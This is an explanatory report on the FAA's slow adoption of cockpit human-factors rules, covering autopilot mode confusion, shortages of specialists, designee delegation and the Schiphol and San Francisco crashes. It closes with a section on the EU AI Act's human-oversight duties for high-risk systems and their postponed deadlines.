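Manufacturers had made some improvements. On some new airplanes, the selected modes and targets appear only on the main flight display, so pilots have to look there rather than at the selection panel. This deals with the 1996 complaint about buttons that lit up whether or not the mode had engaged, but it does not ensure that pilots notice a mode change. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reported Boeing research in which pilots missed 30 to 40 percent of mode changes, even though the display briefly drew a green box around each one.

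Airlines tried to compensate by having pilots call out each mode change. The Flight Safety Foundation (2000) advised that common callouts across fleets were desirable but should not be an overriding demand, because the cockpits differed. Procedures therefore varied along with the displays. An FAA advisory committee on airline training, the ACT ARC, later noted that Airbus and Boeing both recommended calling out mode changes but let each airline write its own procedure. It also noted that research on whether callouts worked was mixed.

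The 2013 group's notes from observers on normal flights help explain the mixed results. The group found that correct callouts and cross-checks did not fully protect crews from mode confusion, and that the crews who avoided it had worked out in advance what the airplane would do. A pilot can read out VNAV SPD correctly and still not foresee that the airplane will miss the next altitude restriction. Standardizing how modes behave would make it easier for pilots who change airplanes to anticipate such things. Standardizing only the labels would help much less.

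On standardization, the group asked for less than SA-6 had. In Recommendation 16 it called for standards that would "encourage consistency" in what pilots see and use, but only for new technologies and operations. That left out the existing mode names, selection panels and switches that the 1996 team had complained about.

The group took a firmer position on flight paths, which it said should be consistent across flight management computers from different manufacturers. These computers turned airplanes at slightly different points on the same route, which made it harder for air traffic controllers to keep them apart. The group supported work on this at RTCA, which develops standards for aviation electronics. Regulators had even raised the idea of mandatory standards for the equipment's form and fit as well as its function.

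The difference in treatment makes sense because inconsistent displays mostly cause trouble for pilots who change airplanes, and an airline can treat that as a training cost. Inconsistent paths cause trouble for people outside the airline, such as controllers, who have a reason to demand a standard because the airline can't train them all to predict every airplane's turns.

### After 2013

None of the three cockpit rules that followed the 1996 report prescribes common mode names or a common layout. The alerting rule comes closest to standardizing displays, because it fixes the meaning of red and limits the use of amber and yellow, but it does not cover ordinary mode changes. Committees at SAE or RTCA can agree on conventions, but manufacturers do not have to follow them unless a regulator adopts them.

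According to The Air Current, the FAA was preparing an Automation Framework with the principles, categories and definitions that it uses to approve highly automated aircraft of all types. Abbott, by then the FAA's chief scientific adviser on cockpit human factors, stressed that the agency distinguishes automation from AI. The framework could make the FAA's decisions more consistent across applicants, but it would not by itself give "open descent" and "flight level change" the same name.

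## Did the FAA build the human factors expertise it was told it needed?

The FAA built some of this expertise. By 2013 it had hired several human factors specialists to help approve airplane designs, but it had trouble replacing those who left and still needed more expertise. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress and outside reviewers pushed it to do more. It is hard to tell how far the agency went because there seems to be no public count of the human factors specialists who work on certification.

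The expertise matters because Section 25.1302 leaves so much to the judgment of whoever reviews a design for the FAA.

### Opinion as the standard in 1996

In 1996 the FAA team found that cockpit approvals depended heavily on the opinions of individual officials. A manufacturer could get different answers for two of its own airplanes, and two companies modifying the same type of airplane could get different answers from different FAA offices.

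The FAA's test pilots had much of the responsibility for representing airline crews, but they were highly experienced and knew what they were testing. A test pilot who flies the descent with the unexpected tailwind is waiting for VNAV PTH to change to VNAV SPD and will probably see it. A human factors specialist is more likely to ask whether ordinary airline pilots would see the change without a warning, and to know how to set up a trial to find out.

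Certification teams did not necessarily include a human factors specialist, and their pilots and engineers did not necessarily have training in the subject. The FAA's 1996 human factors team thought this contributed to poor and inconsistent decisions.

Other FAA staff had gaps in training or flying experience. Pilots who assessed how new airplanes would work in airline service could lack training on the types they were responsible for. Inspectors who oversaw airlines no longer flew as crew members on airline flights, though the rules still allowed it. The team worried that these inspectors might apply assumptions about older airplanes to highly automated ones.

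According to GAO's *Human Factors* (1996), published nine days after the team's report, the FAA already had a policy order on human factors and a chief scientific adviser on the subject. The order made officials responsible for considering human factors in research, but it set no minimum standard for doing so. GAO examined the FAA's research and equipment purchases, not how it approved airliners, but the weakness was similar, since the agency had accepted that human factors were important without deciding how much attention was enough.

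### What Knowledge-8, -9 and -10 asked for

Three of the 1996 recommendations dealt most directly with human factors expertise inside the FAA. The table's last column comes from the status list in the 2013 report.

| Recommendation | What the 1996 team wanted | What the FAA had done by 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-8 | A guide to existing rules and advice on pilot performance, for use in approving airplanes, airline training programs and pilots | Started distributing a "job aid" on human factors in certification; held internal workshops |
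| Knowledge-9 | A systematic program of initial and refresher training in human factors for staff who approve equipment or evaluate crews | Held several workshops; produced an interactive video course on evaluating displays |
| Knowledge-10 | Human factors specialists in the offices that write standards and approve designs, and on certification teams | Hired several specialists, but had difficulty filling their jobs when they left |

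Knowledge-10 went furthest. The team wanted human factors specialists to work on certification in the same way as experts on airframes, engines or flight testing. It proposed six duties for them:

- Review and critique the manufacturer's plans for getting the cockpit approved.
- Take part in some of the development work, to make sure that the design is adequate.
- Review the manufacturer's reports of tests and analyses.
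- Help to develop the certification requirements for cockpits.
- Take part in certification tests.
- Define criteria and measures of performance.

The first two duties would bring a specialist in while the manufacturer could still change the design cheaply. The last would help with the lack of objective standards, which the FAA needed specialists to develop. Until it had those standards, even the specialists would have to rely partly on their own judgment.

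The training in Knowledge-9 covered nine topics, including how crews process information, how people work with automation, and how to evaluate displays. The team wanted the FAA to make it compulsory for test pilots, flight test engineers, and everyone who approved systems that affect how crews interact with the airplane. A few workshops and a video course on displays fell well short of that. The Flight Standards Service, which oversees airlines and their training, was not yet involved in 2013. This was a significant gap because Section 25.1302 assumes pilots have had adequate training on the equipment.

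### More demand than the FAA could meet

In Finding 20, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group reported that the FAA had more human factors specialists than in 1996, especially in the Aircraft Certification Service, which approves designs. The agency's safety organization also had one chief scientific adviser for flight deck human factors and another for maintenance. But demand for this expertise exceeded supply, and the group expected demand to keep growing as new technologies and operations appeared.

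The FAA had created some of that demand itself, because it needed more people who could apply its new rules on flight guidance, alerts and design-related error. These rules all raised questions about how pilots would behave, and the group credited them with drawing more attention to human factors in certification.

The evidence for the shortage is fairly limited. The group relied on interviews and its members' expertise, and did not report how many specialists the FAA had, how many jobs were unfilled or how long manufacturers waited. Six of the group's members worked for the FAA and several others for manufacturers. Both sides could benefit if the agency hired more specialists, but these members were also the people most likely to notice a shortage.

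In 2013 the group drew on the 1996 team's description of FAA staff but softened some of the wording. The 1996 team wrote that the lack of training and expertise "contributes to" poor and inconsistent results, which the group changed to "can contribute." The change suggests that the problem had eased but had not been solved.

In Recommendation 15, which followed from Finding 20, the group called for better processes and guidance for approving designs and operations, and described the education of FAA staff as critical. The recommendation did not include hiring more specialists, which is surprising because the group had just reported that demand exceeded capacity. Educating engineers and test pilots would help them recognize a human factors problem, but difficult cases would still go to the same few specialists.

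### Who counts as a human factors specialist

Even an exact count of human factors specialists would have been hard to interpret, because companies and regulators defined the term differently, as the group reported in Finding 17. Some required formal training in a field such as experimental psychology, industrial engineering or human-computer interaction, while others mainly meant people with experience as pilots or in flight testing.

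There is a reasonable case for the second definition, because an experienced pilot knows what a cockpit is like during a busy approach and a psychologist may not. The group agreed that both kinds of knowledge belonged in the design process and that one person could have both, but it treated them as distinct. It warned that a test pilot's experience should not necessarily override a design concept that others had already validated with crews. The 1996 team had traced some design problems to the strong preferences of a test pilot or a customer's pilot. Such cases seemed less common by 2013, but some cockpits still reflected such preferences.

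Manufacturers also differed in how they used human factors specialists. According to Finding 16, the larger airplane manufacturers had integrated human factors into every stage of design and had done it well. Some smaller companies had no specialists. Others called them in for special projects or for problems that appeared late in the schedule, and some relied on a test pilot or the supplier of the avionics (the cockpit electronics).

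Some airlines told the group that when they asked how parts of the cockpit were meant to work, the airplane's manufacturer could not explain and sent them to the avionics supplier. Nobody had fully written down the reasons for some designs, and only the designer or the supplier knew them. Smaller manufacturers often asked the group where to find the best guidance. In Recommendation 12, the group proposed a collection of core references on cockpit design that everyone could use.

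The group also found that some manufacturers still made decisions from an engineer's point of view rather than that of a crew in service. It thought this probably contributed to pilots' difficulty understanding autopilot modes.

The FAA's shortage of human factors specialists mattered most at smaller companies. A large manufacturer with its own specialists may find a confusing mode change before the FAA sees the design. If neither a small manufacturer nor the FAA's certification team has a specialist, perhaps nobody with the right training will examine the design.

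### Why Cessna expected to wait

The FAA authorizes people outside the agency, called designees, to make some compliance findings, which are formal decisions that a design meets a rule. Some designees are individual engineers, known as designated engineering representatives. Others are "unit members," who work in a company unit that the FAA has authorized to act for it. Many designees work for the company whose designs they judge. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*, the Aircraft Certification Service had 1,889 designees and 63 authorized organizations at the end of 2025.

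The FAA uses charts to list the subjects on which designees may make findings. In its comments on the proposed Section 25.1302, Cessna noted that human factors had no chart. It assumed that the FAA would either keep these findings for itself or let designees make them through "creative use" of a special category on the charts for other systems. Cessna said the agency had previously refused to approve this for human factors specialists. It therefore expected applicants to pay for delays while they waited for the FAA's "limited" human factors specialists. Garmin also found it unclear who would have authority to make findings under the rule.

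The FAA agreed that it needed a plan. It replied that it would not fully delegate these findings until its staff and designees had gained experience with the rule. At first, designees might only recommend findings for the FAA to review. The agency said this was typical of new design rules.

That caution was sensible, because a rule with no pass mark leaves a designee considerable room for judgment, and someone who works for the manufacturer may feel pressure to use it in the company's favor. But supervising designees also takes expertise, so the shortage of specialists made delegation both more attractive to the FAA and harder to do safely.

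The FAA said that applicants who wanted to comply with the European rule could not avoid the wait, the same answer it had given about costs. This was only partly convincing. Cessna had said that EASA could delegate a finding to either the FAA or a designee. If EASA chose the FAA, the applicant would wait for the same few specialists even without an American rule, but if it chose a designee, the American rule would cause the wait.

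On Knowledge-10, the FAA admitted in the same reply that it was still "currently defining the roles and responsibilities" of all the human factors specialists in its Aircraft Certification Service. It planned to work out a formal system of delegation once it had finished. The 1996 team had proposed six duties for these specialists almost seventeen years earlier.

### What reviewers and Congress asked for after the 737 MAX

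The 737 MAX crashes showed how much could depend on this expertise. Boeing had relied on pilots to respond correctly if MCAS activated by mistake. It tested their responses in a simulator, but the NTSB reported in September 2019 that the tests had left out the kind of faulty sensor reading involved in the crashes and the accompanying alerts. That year JATR, the international team that reviewed the airplane's approval, recommended that the FAA expand its certification resources in human factors and thoroughly verify compliance with Section 25.1302. In February 2021 the DOT inspector general reported that weaknesses in the FAA's certification and delegation processes had hindered its oversight of the airplane.

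By then, Congress had passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The Act bars the FAA from delegating a compliance finding on a critical airliner feature, meaning one whose failure could have hazardous or catastrophic results, until the agency has reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human factors. Routine tasks are exempt. For the MAX, those assumptions would have included how pilots would respond to MCAS.

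The restriction gives the FAA's specialists more work. In 2013 the agency could hope to ease its shortage by gradually delegating more findings. For critical features, it must now do the human factors review itself before it delegates anything. The act also authorized money to recruit and keep human factors specialists, among other experts, though an authorization only allows Congress to provide the money later. In addition, the act ordered an education program on how modern cockpit systems affect human performance, which resembles the training the 1996 team asked for in Knowledge-9.

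Under the same act, a panel of experts reviewed companies that make findings on the FAA's behalf, concentrating on Boeing. In February 2024 it reported that Boeing gave human factors less consideration than their importance to safety deserved, and that pilots had too little influence on design. This is hard to reconcile with Finding 16, that the larger manufacturers had integrated human factors well. Boeing may have become worse at this after 2013, or the earlier group, which included Boeing employees, may have been too generous.

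The FAA has since changed its order on authorized organizations. According to its workforce plan for 2026, the revision strengthens the agency's oversight of unit members and clarifies how to deal with interference in their work. These changes should help designees resist pressure from their employers, but do not give designees or the FAA more knowledge of human factors. It is unclear whether the agency ever completed the delegation plan it promised in 2013.

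### No public headcount

The FAA publishes a plan for its safety workforce every year, but these plans contain almost nothing about human factors specialists. In the plan for fiscal 2020, the FAA (2021) wrote that it was targeting people with expertise in human factors, but it did not say how many it wanted or had.

The 2024 plan describes the main occupations among about 7,600 safety employees. The FAA (2024) included physicians, although there were few, because their work was critical. It listed human factors specialists only among the occupations it left out of the description, along with economists, business analysts and program managers.

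The 2026 plan concentrates on inspectors and engineers, who fill 64 percent of the safety organization's jobs funded from its operations budget. The organization had 7,477 employees in January 2026. The FAA wrote that it had added expertise in industrial and systems engineering, partly to improve its oversight of authorized organizations. Some employers accept a background in industrial engineering for human factors specialists, so a few of the new employees might qualify as specialists under some definitions but not others.

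The FAA hired 60 safety engineers in fiscal 2025 and lost 91, according to AVweb's *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers*, and it planned to hire 90 in fiscal 2026. These figures do not cover human factors specialists, who belong to a separate occupation, but they show that the agency still had trouble replacing technical staff, as it had with its specialists in 2013.

The FAA was also short of inspectors. Deputy inspector general Mitch Behm told Congress in March 2026 that the shortage made it hard for the agency to complete required inspections and "retain institutional knowledge," according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns* (2026). An agency with very few specialists in a subject can lose much of its knowledge of that subject when one of them resigns.

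In January 2026 the FAA also announced that about 200 people would move from its safety organization to a new office for managing safety risks across the agency. None of them were inspectors or engineers, so some could have been human factors specialists.

To judge whether the FAA has enough expertise, it would help to know how many certification projects had a human factors specialist from the start, as the 1996 team wanted, and how long applicants waited for one. A headcount would be less useful, and not enough on its own, given the disagreement over who counts as a specialist.

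## Did the delay make flying less safe?

The delay probably caused few deaths, if any, by 2013. A design rule affects only new airplanes, and hardly any airliners that a prompt rule would have covered were flying by then. Pilots kept making errors with modes. In two crashes on approach, in 2009 and 2013, the autothrottle was in a mode that didn't provide the engine power the crew expected. But the designs of both airplanes predated the 1996 report's recommendations.

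### What the 2013 group counted

Most of the evidence that mode errors persisted comes from the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, which combined several kinds of data because each had different weaknesses.

| Data | Number | How the group or its suppliers selected them |
|---|---|---|
| Accident reports, worldwide | 26 | Accidents after the 1996 report that involved the group's subject, with a final report by July 2009 |
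| Major incident reports, worldwide | 20 | Same conditions, for events that a formal board investigated but did not class as accidents |
| Voluntary reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System | 734 | Keyword search of reports from 2001 to 2007, then a check for relevance |
| Airline flights with a trained observer in the cockpit, worldwide | 9,155 | Samples of normal flights, supplied as combined results |
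| Observers' written accounts | Over 2,200 | Flights on which the observer rated the crew's use of automation as poor, marginal or outstanding |

The group also interviewed eleven airlines and other operators, six manufacturers and a training organization.

For each accident and incident, members filled in an online form recording the systems involved, any problems with design, operation or training, the threats the crew faced, the errors they made, and any unsafe state the airplane got into. They coded what the investigators or pilots had written and did not reanalyze the events, so if an investigator never asked about modes, the form would show no mode error. The group found that agencies around the world differed considerably in what they covered.

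Mode selection errors appeared in 27 percent of the accidents, or seven of the 26. Other problems were more common. In over half of the accidents, pilots were out of the control loop, meaning they were not closely involved in flying the airplane and were not ready to take over. Crews had trouble coordinating in more than 60 percent. A single accident could count toward all three categories.

According to the observers' accounts, how pilots used modes contributed to more than 40 percent of the poor or marginal ratings for automation use during takeoff and climb, and during descent, approach and landing.

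Selecting the wrong mode is a different error from missing a mode change. The group's example of a poor selection is a Pinnacle Airlines regional jet that crashed in Missouri in October 2004. Its crew climbed in vertical speed mode, which holds a rate of climb even as the airplane loses speed, and reached 41,000 feet with dangerously little energy. The 27 percent figure therefore provides little evidence about indirect mode changes. The group's evidence on those came mainly from its interviews, in which airlines described them as common.

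Neither percentage measures how often problems occur across all flights. The group picked the 26 accidents because they involved the systems it was studying, and it warned readers not to treat its figures as frequencies for all accidents. If the number of such accidents fell by half and mode errors still appeared in 27 percent of them, flying would be much safer but the figure would be the same. The group did not code a matching set of accidents from before 1996, so the figure cannot show whether mode errors had become more or less common. The 40 percent is a share of bad ratings, so it does not show how many flights received one.

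The observers' accounts are more useful for understanding why crews got confused. The group used them to conclude that anticipating what a mode would do protected crews better than making correct callouts did. The crews who avoided confusion also briefed each other in more depth than their procedures required. Several airlines told the group they had stressed mode awareness so heavily that the broader job of managing the flight path suffered. These points support Section 25.1302's emphasis on predictable behavior.

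### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009 a Boeing 737-800 crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometers short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, killing nine of the 135 people on board. The final report came out in May 2010, too late for the crash to be included in the group's set of 26.

According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the trouble began when the left of the airplane's two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground, gave a reading of minus 8 feet while the airplane was still far above the ground. The system accepted the reading as valid. The first officer was flying with the right autopilot, which used the correct height from the right altimeter, but the autothrottle used the left altimeter.

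As the airplane left 2,000 feet to descend to the runway, the autothrottle went into "retard flare," a mode meant for the last 27 feet before touchdown, and reduced the engines to idle. To stay on the glide slope as the speed fell, the autopilot had to keep raising the nose.

Both pilots' displays showed RETARD where they would normally have shown MCP SPD, the label for holding the selected speed. Nothing on the cockpit recording suggests that any of the three pilots present noticed. Idle thrust also looked right at first, because air traffic control had brought the airplane in above the glide slope and the crew needed to lose both height and speed. The board calculated that what the crew saw matched what they expected for about 75 of the 100 seconds before the stall warning. After that, they had to notice that the engines were not speeding up, which was hard because nothing changed to draw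 their attention. They were also busy with a landing checklist that was running late.

The airplane's speed dropped below the selected 144 knots at 750 feet. At 126 knots, the frame around the speed reading turned amber and flashed. The stall warning came at 460 feet, and the first officer pushed the thrust levers forward. The captain then took control, and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the levers back to idle. The crew applied full thrust nine seconds after the warning began, but by then the airplane had stalled and was too low to recover.

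The board blamed more than the design. The approach was not stable at 1,000 feet, so the airline's procedures required the crew to abandon it. Simulator tests showed that applying full thrust immediately after the stall warning would have saved the airplane. However, no manual or training course explained to pilots that the autothrottle depended on the left altimeter even when the right autopilot was flying. The board called this arrangement a relic of the original 737. It also cited research indicating that mode displays of this kind do not support human monitoring very well, and recommended that Boeing, the FAA and EASA assess an audible low-speed warning.

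Boeing had known this could happen. In 2004 its safety review board discussed two flights on which a negative height reading had triggered the same mode, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing concluded that this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots received enough warnings to step in. The authorities had made a similar assumption about the A320's descent controls.

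From 2006, Boeing delivered new 737s with software that compared the two altimeters. About 1,200 older airplanes, including the one that crashed, had a different manufacturer's autothrottle and could not use the software. No authority made the software mandatory, and the board's tests showed that it could not always prevent the unwanted mode.

### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, four days after Section 25.1302 took effect, a Boeing 777 struck a seawall at San Francisco airport. Three of the 307 people on board died. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) describes a crew who did not realize that the autothrottle had stopped controlling their speed.

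The airplane was too high on an approach in clear weather. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected flight level change, a mode that takes the airplane to the altitude set on the control panel. But according to the Flight Safety Foundation, he had set that altitude to 3,000 feet less than a minute earlier, in case the crew had to abandon the landing. The airplane was below 3,000 feet, so the system began a climb.

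The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. The pilot flying thought the autothrottle would resume controlling speed after he overrode it. He also counted on a feature, often called "wake-up," that turns the autothrottle on if the airplane gets too slow. The 777 had this feature, but it did not work in HOLD.

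At 500 feet the airplane had just slowed to the correct approach speed of 137 knots, which may have looked reassuring, but the engines were still at idle. The crew noticed the low speed at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet. Three seconds before impact, the speed had fallen to 103 knots, according to AIN's *Asiana critical Boeing 777s autothrottle design* (2014).

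The NTSB named the crew's handling of the descent and poor monitoring of speed among the probable causes. It listed the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot as a contributing factor, and found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had not adequately explained these systems. It called for a simpler design, better training, and a low-energy alert suited to the approach, since the existing low-speed alert was intended for cruising flight.

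Boeing and Asiana disagreed about the design. Boeing argued that the pilots' actions and departures from procedure had kept the autothrottle from resuming speed control. Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the speed but, according to KQED, said the autothrottle should have maintained a safe speed anyway. NTSB member Robert Sumwalt, quoted by AOPA, thought the pilot had expected "the airplane would do something for him that it wasn't designed to do." He added that the pilot's training might have misled him.

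At least one test pilot had made the same mistake. FlightGlobal reported that on an earlier test flight the autothrottle went into a hold mode, and the pilot let the speed fall because he expected the autothrottle to "wake up" and add thrust. He eventually added it himself. After six flights in the new Boeing 787 in May 2011, EASA noted that the wake-up feature did not work in some modes. It wrote that pilots might consider this an "inconsistency," although certification did not require the feature.

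In both accidents the display named the active mode correctly, so the airplanes already met the old rule on mode displays. The pilots needed to understand what RETARD and HOLD meant for their speed over the next minute. Paragraph (c) of Section 25.1302 deals with that kind of problem, but that alone doesn't show that an earlier rule would have prevented the crashes.

### Which airplanes would an earlier rule have covered?

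The FAA received the draft in June 2004. If it had worked at the pace of its own flight guidance rule, it would have finished in the middle of 2008. At EASA's pace, it would have finished by September 2007. An unusually fast agency might have finished in about two years, by the middle of 2006.

None of these dates would have brought either accident airplane under the rule, and even a rule issued with the 1996 report would have come too late. The 777 was among the airplanes the FAA team studied for that report. The 737-800 belongs to a family that Boeing introduced in 1997, so Boeing must have applied for approval well before then.

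A rule based on the 2004 draft could not have prevented the group's 26 accidents either, because all of them had final reports by July 2009. A manufacturer that applied for approval in 2006 or later could hardly have had a new airliner in service by then, let alone one that had crashed and been the subject of a final report.

Airbus and Boeing each brought out one all-new large airliner between 2004 and 2013. The A380 received approval in December 2006 and the 787 in August 2011. Whether a prompt rule would have covered them depends on Section 21.17 of the federal aviation regulations. Under that section, an application for an airliner normally lasts five years. If approval takes longer, the manufacturer can extend the application, but it must then meet the rules in force on a later date of its choice, no more than five years before the approval.

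The date that determined which rules applied to the A380 could have been as early as December 2001, before the draft rule existed. Boeing applied for approval of the 787 in March 2003 and waited more than eight years for it, so the 787's date could have been August 2006. A rule in force by then would normally have applied to the 787, but a rule from 2007 or 2008 might not have. To be certain of covering the 787, the FAA would have had to turn the draft into a rule within 26 months. EASA may have needed 39 months to do the same. A slightly later rule might still have covered a few business jets, such as the Gulfstream G650 and G280, which the FAA approved in 2012.

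The 787 is therefore the airliner on which the delay is most likely to have made a difference, and EASA had already commented on its autothrottle behavior. If Section 25.1302 had been in the 787's certification basis, officials would have had stronger grounds to insist that Boeing show ordinary pilots would know when the wake-up feature was unavailable. The rule still might not have changed the design. Boeing could have pointed to years of service on the 777 or offered to explain the feature better in training, and the rule sets no pass/fail threshold for judging whether either response would have been enough.

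An earlier rule might also have helped older airplanes indirectly, because manufacturers studying design-related error on new airplanes might have applied some of what they learned to the older ones. But such study has limits, as the 737's altimeter problem shows. Boeing used a simulator to examine how pilots would respond to it, and still decided that they would have enough warning.

The authorities could act more directly on airplanes already in service by issuing an airworthiness directive, which orders owners to correct an unsafe condition. Between 1999 and 2008, Boeing received 12 reports of a false height triggering the retard flare mode on this family of 737s, too few for the hours the fleet had flown to require action. But the Dutch Safety Board noted that the fault could trigger this mode only during an approach, a short part of each flight, so the usual calculation might understate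 the risk. The board also found that pilots had not reported most of the altimeter problems. A mandatory fix for the autothrottle could have protected the Turkish crew, but no version of Section 25.1302 could have.

Europe had its own requirements from September 2007. After that, the missing American rule mattered mainly for new designs that nobody planned to sell in Europe and for some modifications of older designs. Any harm from the delay would therefore have come mostly from the years before then, when neither authority had the rule.

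### What the falling accident rate can show

The working group credited the record low accident rate of 2013 to better airplane systems, training, procedures and safety data, among other things. Automation itself had helped by reducing workload and making flight paths more precise. So accidents did not visibly rise during the years without a general rule on design-related error.

This does not show that pilots had stopped losing track of modes, because other equipment can keep a mode error from becoming a crash. The group found that mandatory terrain warning systems, along with approach procedures that guide the airplane's descent, had significantly reduced the risk of flying a working airplane into the ground, as happened near Strasbourg and Cali. A crew who make the same mistakes with a modern terrain warning system have a better chance of pulling up in time, even if the cockpit is just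 as confusing. The system helps less when an airplane is running out of speed close to a runway, where it is supposed to be near the ground.

The low rate also makes the effect of a design rule nearly impossible to measure. If mode selection errors contributed to seven relevant accidents worldwide in about 13 years, a rule that prevented one in ten of them would have prevented fewer than one, even if it had applied to every airplane.

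The other reason to think the delay did limited harm is that training improved, including for pilots of existing airplanes such as the 737 and 777. But the group cited a 2011 Boeing survey in which 61 percent of pilots said they had difficulty with the flight management system several times during their first six months on a new type. Only 25 percent said their training had prepared them adequately. The pilots wanted more training on automation surprises and mode transitions, among other subjects. After the San Francisco crash, investigators found that other Asiana pilots shared some of the accident pilot's gaps in understanding of the autothrottle.

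Any harm from the delay could also appear long after 2013, because the changed product rule can let a manufacturer carry older cockpit logic into a new version of an aircraft. The 787s Boeing delivers today come from a design whose approval process began a decade before the FAA issued Section 25.1302.

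## What do current rules on human oversight of AI require?

Human oversight rules require that people be able to monitor an AI system, understand its output and intervene. The European Union's general AI law, the AI Act, includes this requirement, but lawmakers have postponed the main duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Aviation is handled separately, and the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has proposed specifications for it. The United States has no general federal equivalent, only narrower duties and a voluntary accord.

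### Which AI systems the EU rules cover

The oversight duties apply only to AI systems that the act classes as high-risk. The first group covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The second covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. An AI safety component of such a product is high-risk if the product law requires an independent assessment.

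In July 2026 EU lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes AI systems used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A provider can also claim an exemption for a use listed in Annex III if the system poses no significant risk of harm, but it must document its reasoning.

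A company cannot avoid the high-risk class by having a person check an AI system's output. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) treat human involvement as irrelevant to classification because it does not change what the system is for. The draft guidelines are not binding, and the Commission still plans separate guidelines on how to meet the high-risk requirements.

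### What the provider must build in

The act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a software company sells a system that ranks job applicants and a supermarket chain uses it to decide whom to interview, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

Article 14 mainly addresses the provider. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and must supply it in a way that enables the overseers to do five things. The examples in the right-hand column are not part of the law.

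| What overseers must be able to do | What it could mean for the hiring system |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Recruiters know that the ranking is less reliable for people with unusual careers |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Practice cases include unsuitable applicants whom the system ranked highly |
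| Interpret the output correctly | Recruiters know whether a score of 80 is a probability or a position relative to other applicants |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A recruiter can interview someone near the bottom of the ranking |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Stopping the ranking also stops automatic rejection letters |

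These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate," and the oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For instance, the software company could design the system to require a reason before a recruiter rejects anyone, or it could instruct the supermarket chain to have a second recruiter review a sample of rejections.

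Human oversight is meant to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the act's other requirements. The provider must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.

Article 14 does not define "effectively." It does not specify what share of errors overseers must catch or how quickly they must react. It requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but does not require the provider to show that overseers resist it.

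The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority must each verify it separately. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that two checks would be disproportionate.

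### What the deployer must do

The supermarket chain, as the deployer, has its own duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority," as well as support. It can decide how to organize its staff and other resources for this.

The deployer must also monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed could create a risk of the kind the act defines, it must stop using the system and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. It must keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

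An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. A deployer of a system listed in Annex III must tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them, so the chain would have to inform its applicants.

Article 26 requires training for the people assigned to oversight. Article 4 is broader and covers the "AI literacy" of everyone who operates or uses AI for a provider or deployer, whether or not the system is high-risk. It originally required companies to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. The European Parliament and Council weakened this duty in 2026, partly because of the burden on small companies. Companies must now take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The change did not affect the training requirement in Article 26.

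### When the duties apply

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties were to apply later. The 2026 amendments delayed the duties for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

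The EU's Official Journal published the European Parliament and Council's amendments on 24 July 2026. They took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. Lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay: technical standards and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise companies.

Many systems already on the market will be exempt for longer. Under Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system first sold or put into service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The explanatory preamble extends this exemption to later copies. If the software company lawfully sold one copy of its hiring system in November 2027, it could keep selling that system to new customers without meeting Article 14, as long as the design did not change significantly.

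Providers and deployers of AI systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

The Commission can also limit particular requirements of the AI Act, including Article 14, for products such as medical devices, where existing product laws already give equal or better protection. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027, and the overall level of protection must not fall.

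### The standards meant to make Article 14 testable

EU product laws often set broad requirements and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards organizations write at the European Commission's request. Providers do not have to use these standards. But once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, authorities presume that a system built to it meets the corresponding legal requirements, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. An authority that disagrees has to prove that the system does not comply.

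The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes this work as a guide for testing compliance.

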